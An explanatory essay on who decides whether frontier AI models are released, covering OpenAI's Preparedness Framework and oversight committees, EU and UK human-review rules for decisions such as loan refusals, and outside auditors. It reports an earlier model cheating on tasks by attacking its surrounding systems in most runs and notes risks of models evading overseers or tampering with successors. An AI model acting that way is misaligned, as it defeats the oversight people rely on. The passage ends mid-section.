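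When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk, and any gaps in the information. The report has to cover both malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

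The Safety Advisory Group then makes one of three findings:

- it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and recommends deployment;
- it needs more evidence that the safeguards work;
- the safeguards are not enough, and it recommends different conditions of release or stronger safeguards.

The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already create, and aims to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

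OpenAI does not put a number on "sufficiently minimize". About one in twelve of the prohibited requests in the Astra test got past the model's refusals. Other safeguards might still catch them, but the group has to judge how many may get through. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements on this point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the update, welcomed its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

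Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, management makes the final decision, through the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. This person accepts any residual risk and decides whether the release goes ahead. They can also decide without the group's participation, and the appendix expressly rules out a "filibuster" by the group. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions needed for the group. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive also has the last word within management on where to set the thresholds.

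The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. It can review decisions and require reports from management, and the full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The procedure does not require the committee's approval before a release.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would develop the framework further to unify its newer safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November. In early November it was still using the old ratings and classified its GPT-6 Cyber model as Critical, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'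 cybersecurity rating* reported.

The delay matters because version 2 left the standard for Critical models unwritten. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. It then rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, before it had updated the framework. OpenAI can reply that it paused part of Astra's training and set out the required safeguards in August and September. Even so, the company wrote the standard and judged its own model against it within a few weeks, while it had a model to release, which a threshold set in advance should prevent.

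OpenAI has changed its practice without waiting for the new document. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research in closed test environments, use by employees, and public release. A model needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

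These reviews come before a decision about release, as supporters of safety committees have asked, but it is less clear who conducts them. OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every deployment in scope. If the new wording makes the group's involvement optional, the teams that build a model could approve its progress themselves, which the rewritten framework would need to rule out.

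### The legal powers of the Safety and Security Committee

The committee initially made recommendations on safety. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter.

Its powers gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, that the change would not sacrifice the nonprofit's mission, and it accepted conditions from both.

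Under those conditions, the committee remains part of the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices across the company. It can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is stronger than the one Appendix B describes, because the committee can use it without first showing that a test was wrong or that management broke a rule. It could, for example, hold back a model rated below High because it did not trust the tests.

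The conditions are also meant to limit commercial pressure. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The conditions expressly mention the committee's power to halt a release, but not a power to halt a training run or the use of a model by OpenAI's own staff. The committee could argue that its power to require safeguards extends to these, since it oversees development as well as deployment. But it would be relying on an interpretation of the conditions at the stage where its supporters say the gravest risks arise.

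Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, still chairs the committee. In September 2024 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano joined in September 2026 and is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to TuttoTech. He can therefore question the company's evidence as a specialist. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

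### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives its main safety official a share in the decision. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force through 2025, staff sent reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decided together whether to proceed, and had to share their decision, the reports and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

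The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of the company's directors, rising over time to a majority. The trust cannot stop a particular model, but it can choose directors who would be willing to. Its power to elect directors comes from the company's charter, so it does not depend on the wording of the safety policy, which changed considerably in version 3.0, effective February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

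Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. Under the February 2025 version, when a model approached one of these levels, staff drew up a response plan, which a governance body such as the AGI Safety Council had to approve. A model that reached a level could go on general release only after such a body found its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research.

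| Company | Who prepares or recommends | Who decides on release | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and conditions) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The nonprofit's board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic (policy version 2) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board, some of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |
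| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Staff who write the response plan and safety case | An internal council must first accept the safety case | No body independent of management has a stated role |

A company can therefore be strong at one stage and weak at another. Google DeepMind's councils must agree before a release, while OpenAI's advisory group does not have to, but the councils' members work for Google. OpenAI's outside check is formally the strongest of the three, since a committee of the controlling nonprofit can stop a release directly. At Anthropic, the safety officer takes part in the decision from the start, but makes it jointly with a superior.

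### What the European code asks for

The European Union has turned the question of who is responsible into a formal commitment. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary text that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. The chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and asks the developer to assign four responsibilities:

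- oversight, which a committee of the board or another suitable independent body can hold;
- ownership of the risk, which falls to the executives who run the activities that create it, such as research and product development;
- support and monitoring, for which the code suggests an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities;
- assurance, in which internal auditors or outside assessors check whether the process works and report to the overseers.

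The developer must also give these people enough money, staff and authority, and encourage employees to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The code suggests who might hold each responsibility, but a developer can assign them differently and still comply.

This division prevents the head of research from being the only executive who watches the risks of the research. But it does not settle who makes the final decision on a model. The chief executive can still approve a release over the chief risk officer's objection if the company can show that it kept the remaining risk at an acceptable level.

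OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. The legal definition of severe harm is much broader than the company's own and includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, relying more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

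Two subsidiaries share the legal responsibility. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in the United States, while OpenAI Ireland is the provider of the models in the EU, where its board of directors oversees systemic risk. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for who approves a release, so the chief executive's role is unchanged. The Irish directors could presumably refuse to place a model on the European market, because their company is the legal provider. OpenAI does not explain what would happen if they disagreed with management in the United States or with the nonprofit's committee.

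OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating this document. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight, publishes them with its reasons within 30 days, and reassesses the document at least once a year. It applies the document mainly to models released to the public, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade the people and systems overseeing it. The public commitments therefore cover development least, although that is the period that most worries supporters of safety committees.

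### The objection that management decides first

Critics who accept the case for a safety committee can still object that these companies haven't built one. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the advisory group, can bypass it, accepts the residual risk and decides on the release. If the problem is that the developer gains from a release while others bear the harm, this procedure leaves the first decision with the person under the most pressure to release.

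OpenAI's reply has to rest on the second stage. The chief executive can decide quickly and is clearly accountable, while the board can reverse the decision and the committee can halt a release. The company also makes it harder to overrule the advisory group quietly by documenting the group's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information, and OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. Employees who see the company ignore a warning could report a violation of the framework.

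The second stage works only if the committee acts in time. Suppose management approves a model on Monday for release on Thursday. A committee with the power to halt has three days to read the reports, find the weak point, meet and give an order. If it does nothing, the model is released. If the company needed the committee's consent, the model would wait until the members were satisfied. A power to halt may be enough if the evidence is usually clear. If the evidence is as hard to interpret as Astra's early test scores, requiring consent is much safer, because the company can't release the model while the committee is still in doubt.

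If the committee had to consent to every release, models would queue for approval, as tools do when an employer's council reviews every one, and members would soon be approving models after reading a summary. OpenAI could require consent only for models rated Critical, much as NVIDIA reserves committee approval for its highest level of risk. There are few such models, and a mistake with one could kill thousands of people. OpenAI could apply the same rule to the start of a large training run, where the committee's power is least explicit.

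A second reply is that a committee can hold back only its own company's model, and a rival may release a similar one in the meantime. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The rule limits a race to the bottom but also gives managers a reason to argue for fewer safeguards whenever a competitor releases such a model first.

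Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed industry-wide rules, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported. Every developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that more careful companies would not fall behind competitors. The first threshold would depend on how well people can still monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI's pause in training and testing in September 2026 had hurt the company competitively. Their proposal would reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding back a model, but each company would still need someone internally with the authority to do so.

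## The case for a person who reviews each decision

A council or safety committee approves a system for everyone it will affect, and even a system that deserves approval will make wrong decisions about some people. Suppose a bank's scoring model refuses Elena a €10,000 loan because she scores 46 out of 100 and the cut-off is 50. Her record shows 11 months without a salary and two unpaid phone bills. It does not show that she spent those months nursing her mother, that she has since started a permanent job, or that the phone company had charged her for somebody else's contract.

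Supporters of individual review argue that the bank owes Elena a judgement by a person who can weigh what the model left out. If 20 of every 100 people with data like hers fail to repay, the model may be accurate for the group, but the bank still doesn't know whether she belongs to the 20 or the 80. A loan officer can ask for her employment contract and the phone company's letter. The bank could improve the model, for example by adding a field for career breaks, but nobody can list in advance every circumstance that might matter.

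They also want someone to be accountable for the result. Elena can ask a loan officer for reasons, and the bank can retrain or discipline an officer whose reasons are poor. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's AI law, says people often can't find out why an AI system produced a result, so it may be hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit.

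Supporters of reviewing each decision only have to claim that a person with extra information can correct some of a model's mistakes, not that people are more accurate than models on average. Experiments can test whether reviewers do this in practice. One objection is that loan officers have prejudices and bad days, while a model gives the same score to the same data. An applicant whom a prejudiced officer would refuse might prefer the model. The argument for review is also weaker for a benefit that depends only on age and address, because a reviewer can add little beyond checking that both are correct.

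### What the provider must make possible

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, a category that includes credit scoring and hiring tools. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (such as a bank) to carry out, or both. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

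The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults, so a loan officer should know if the model does badly with people who have had career breaks;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether 46 points means a 46% chance of repayment or only a position on a scale;
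- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In Elena's case, disregarding the output could mean judging her documents without the score. Overriding it would mean approving the loan despite the score, and reversing it would mean undoing a refusal the bank had already sent. The safe state depends on the system. A bank can switch off its model and send applications to staff, but an insulin pump that stops may endanger the patient.

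Article 14 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. But if the second person sees the first one's answer and tends to follow it, the figure could be close to 10%.

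Police, migration, border and asylum authorities need not follow the two-person rule if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Some of the people with the most to lose from a false match may therefore have less protection. Article 26 provides a partial substitute when police search for a suspect in recorded material. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output, and in most cases they need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours.

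### What the deployer must do

The provider can make oversight possible, but only the bank, as the deployer, can assign someone to do it. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in its wording of May 2026, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers may decide how to organise their own staff and resources for this purpose.

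The same article contains duties that help reviewers notice when a system is going wrong. Deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities;
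- tell people that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them.

Under the last duty, job applicants would learn that a tool had helped to rank them. Banks that comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law count as having met the duty to monitor the system, but they must still assign competent reviewers.

The European Commission's *Article 27*, also in the wording of May 2026, requires a written assessment of the risks to people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and the assessment must cover human oversight. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Elena's bank must therefore carry out the assessment, while a private employer with a hiring tool usually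 does not have to.

Before first using the model, the bank has to describe the process it will use the model in, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and complaint procedures. The bank sends the results to the national regulator, called the market surveillance authority, and updates the assessment when something in it changes. It may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case. If the bank has a governance council, the assessment is a natural place to state whether the council can suspend the model and who hears a complaint like Elena's.

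### Reviewers as a safeguard in the risk assessment

Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Reviewers are therefore among the last safeguards between the model and the applicant. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technical association VDE, describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify in its own risk management.

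As with the radiologists and the CT tool, the residual risk depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch, but here the provider estimates the risk while the bank employs the reviewers and sets their working conditions. If the provider assumes that bank staff will correct 700 of the model's 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, but they have time to correct only 100, the provider may never find out unless the bank reports how its reviewers perform.

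Spain's AI supervisory agency advises in a non-binding guide that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding the checks and governance must be (AESIA, 2025). A risk assessment can follow the same rule. If a provider or bank has no evidence that its reviewers catch errors, it shouldn't count on them to lower the risk, and it needs a more accurate model, a narrower use or a cut-off that refuses fewer people.

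### Dates, guidelines and the missing standard

Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Kind of system | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III | Credit scoring, recruitment, life and health insurance, education | 2 December 2027 |
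| AI in products that EU safety law covers, listed in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The dates are fixed, so they apply even if the technical standards are late again. But a system that reaches the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. If Elena's bank installs a model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design, it could presumably still use the model in 2028 without meeting Article 14.

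Official guidance is also late. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a 2 February deadline, and took comments until 23 June (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It does not appear to have published a final version by late November. The draft covers only whether a system is high-risk. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements themselves, so a bank still has no official explanation of what "necessary support" for a reviewer includes.

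Under the EU draft, human involvement has no effect on a system's classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A bank therefore can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. Splitting the score and the cut-off into two programs wouldn't help the bank either, because the draft treats linked systems as one if together they materially influence a decision. Under Kupor's rules for US federal hiring, by contrast, a ranking tool can leave the high-impact category if a person reads each application carefully enough.

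A technical standard would give providers more detail and a strong reason to follow it. The law presumes that a system complies with the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has published in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

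Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, separate from the one on logging. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN lists clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers, the independence of people who check biometric matches, and limits on residual risk when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. Another clause covers testing for automation bias. If that clause stays in the final version, providers may need evidence about how people behave with their systems as well as how accurate the models are.

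### When a credit score is itself the decision

If the bank refuses Elena before December 2027, she has to rely mainly on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal can count as such a decision.

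An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a lender could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

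Staff almost always handle a loan case at some point, so lenders could argue that a decision was not "solely" automated. The EU Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it worked, but withheld the weight of each item as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

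The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision, if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse almost all consumer loan applications when the applicant has a poor score. They also wanted the woman to be able to get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she could seek an explanation only from the bank, which generally wouldn't know.

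If Elena's 46 points came from an outside agency and the bank refused nearly everyone below 50, the agency would therefore need one of the three exceptions. The court did not define "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99 of 100 cases seems clearly to meet that test, and one that departs from it in a third of cases probably doesn't, but banks in between are harder to classify. Agreement rates are also ambiguous evidence, because careful loan officers would usually agree with an accurate score. A regulator therefore has to look at how the officers reach their decisions.

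In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. One way to do this is to say how different data would have changed the outcome. If the bank told Elena that she would have scored 55 without the unpaid phone bills, she would know which document to send.

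Under the GDPR, unlike under the AI Act, a reviewer with real influence takes a decision out of the scope of Article 22, so organisations have an incentive to claim they have one. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines finalised in 2018, which warned that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

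### British and Canadian rules

The United Kingdom has put the same idea into law. In February 2026, new provisions from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or economic situation. The government can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

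The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers should take an active part and not apply recommendations routinely. They should weigh and interpret each recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British lender can fully automate most significant decisions, though the limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. But if the lender wrongly claims that the original review was meaningful, the applicant gets neither a meaningful review nor these safeguards.

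Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases the required human involvement on the stakes of the decision. It covers federal departments, so it would not apply to Elena's bank, and it includes systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any impact is reversible and brief. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are irreversible and perpetual. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

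The questionnaire deducts 15% from a system's impact score if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for mitigation. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum score, so a system that scores 55% before the deduction can drop to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the decision. The department's promises about consultation and data quality can therefore substitute for a reviewer, which is reasonable only if it keeps them. But the rule concentrates reviewers' time on the decisions that affect people most.

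### Six conditions for a meaningful review

The rules differ in wording and legal effect, but together they suggest a test that someone could apply to any reviewer:

- information: the reviewer sees the whole file and the main reasons for the score, and can ask for more;
- time: the reviewer has long enough to read the material and follow up on doubts;
- competence: the reviewer understands both lending and the model's known weaknesses;
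- authority: the reviewer can change the outcome without needing a favour from someone else;
- freedom to disagree: the reviewer's pay, targets and prospects do not suffer because of a well-founded override;
- a record: the reviewer writes down the outcome and the reasons, so that others can check them.

The EU and British rules clearly support the conditions of information, competence and authority. Articles 14 and 26 do not mention time, but a bank that gave its reviewers far too little of it could hardly claim to have given them the necessary support. Freedom to disagree also has to be inferred, from the words "authority" and "support". It may be the condition that organisations break most easily, because an ordinary sales or speed target is enough to break it. As for the record, Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs, but these might show that a reviewer pressed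 a button without showing why.

### Two reviewers, one refusal

Suppose Elena's application goes to Marc and an identical one goes to Ruth in another branch. Both work seven and a half hours a day. Marc's branch expects him to review 300 refusals in that time, while Ruth has 18 to review.

| Condition | Marc | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The score and the word "refuse" | The full file, the three factors that lowered the score most, and a statement from Elena |
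| Time | 90 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Competence | A course on how to use the screen | Training in lending and in the model's errors with career breaks |
| Authority | Needs a manager's signature to approve | Can approve loans of up to €15,000 |
| Freedom to disagree | Overrides slow him down and count against him if the loan goes bad | The bank checks samples of her approvals and her refusals by the same standard |
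| Record | A click and a time | A paragraph of reasons |

Marc agrees with the model. Ruth sees that the salary gap and the phone bills account for most of the low score, so she calls Elena and asks for documents. The phone company confirms its mistake in a letter, and the employment contract shows take-home pay of €2,100 a month. A four-year loan at 7% would cost about €240 a month, which Ruth judges Elena can afford. She approves the loan and records why.

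Ruth could also have refused. If the documents had revealed another large debt, her refusal would have been as meaningful as her approval, and Elena would have had reasons she could respond to. The model may be right about most of Marc's 300 cases, so the test doesn't imply that he is usually wrong, but he has almost no way to find out which ones the model got wrong.

The bank's statistics could record both cases as human decisions, but their legal positions differ. Marc's refusal would probably count as solely automated under the GDPR, so the bank would need an exception and would have to offer Elena a proper review. British law would lead to much the same safeguards. Once the AI Act's rules apply, the bank would also struggle to show that Marc had the authority and support that Article 26 requires. Ruth's decision should fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, since she looked at evidence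 that the score left out and was free to depart from the score. The model remains high-risk under the AI Act in both cases.

Reviews like Ruth's are expensive. At 25 minutes each, reviewing 20,000 refusals a year takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time staff. At €40 an hour, that costs about €333,000, or about €480 per correction if the reviewers correct 700 wrongful refusals. Marc's method takes 500 hours and costs €20,000. A bank might find the higher cost worthwhile because some of the people it would have turned away become good customers, but a public agency with a fixed budget would have to take the money from something else.

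To limit the work, the bank could review only the refusals closest to the cut-off. This would include Elena, who scored 46 points, but not an applicant who scored 20 and has a worse error in their file. It could instead review only the cases where applicants ask, but then people who don't know their rights, or are too discouraged to use them, would get no review. Both methods also miss loans that the model approves but the borrower can't repay. Reviewing a small random sample of all decisions, including approvals, would give the bank some idea of what it was missing.

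If the bank can spare only 90 seconds per decision, it would do better to say so. It could tell applicants that the decision is automated, offer a review by someone like Ruth to anyone who asks, and not list Marc as a safeguard in its risk assessment.

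## The case for outside auditors and regulators

If Elena's bank listed Marc as a safeguard, its managers would have little reason to correct the entry, because his method costs €20,000 a year and Ruth's costs €333,000. Marc may know that 90 seconds is too short, but his manager sets his targets. The bank's council reads an assessment that the managers wrote. The managers would have no say over an outside auditor's career, and the auditor could sit beside Marc for a day, time him and have someone reread 200 of his refusals.

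Supporters of outside scrutiny argue that companies developing the most capable models profit from a release while putting other people at risk. Even an independent committee of the board learns about a model mainly from the staff who built it. An outside auditor with separate access to the logs can check whether a test ran as the company described. Evaluators who work with several developers can also compare the developers' practices.

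Employees could pass on the same information, but may fear for their jobs. OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, the company's own committees will hear less from staff too.

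Outside evaluators also need to start early. Until recently they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that this is too late, partly because a model in internal use could already tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on what the company does, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

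### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026: *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

| Layer | Task | Reports to |
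|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use; keep them from hacking other systems | The board committee |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The board committee |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three and make sure the company fixes what they find | Nobody outside the company |

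Suppose a company has a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever an agent connects to an outside network, but one in ten test machines lacks it. The engineers who run the monitor may not notice. The checking team should find the gap and have it closed. If the team reports the problem as solved but the auditor finds machines without the monitor a month later, the committee hears both accounts and can ask management to explain.

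The committee's power to act on what it hears depends on the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could presumably serve as the fourth layer, and the company's agreements with two state attorneys general allow the committee to halt a release. The accord gives the other companies' committees no comparable power.

On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reported that the companies must also announce a plan and timetable for introducing the internal controls by that date. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. An auditor who starts work in December may therefore have to wait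 a month for the minimum standards.

The companies will write those standards themselves, coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Business Standard noted that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two auditors could therefore examine equally risky companies and reach opposite conclusions because they used different tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that cooperation on standards also raises antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

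The accord also sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and a signatory that never hired an auditor would break its commitment without facing legal sanction under the accord. The four layers don't include a duty to publish, so an auditor could fulfil its role by reporting a serious fault to the committee without the public learning of it.

### METR's access to Anthropic

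Anthropic and OpenAI, which have since given outsiders the most access, promised it before the accord. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months and can check whether it follows its stated training and safety practices. Amodei wants them to report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he hopes companies can then agree to slow down together, because outsiders could verify that each one is keeping its word. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

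Anthropic started with METR, giving six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing what they cover.

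The terms are better than some evaluators expected. Reuters had reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, but a source said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

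### OpenAI's pilot assessments

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined project:

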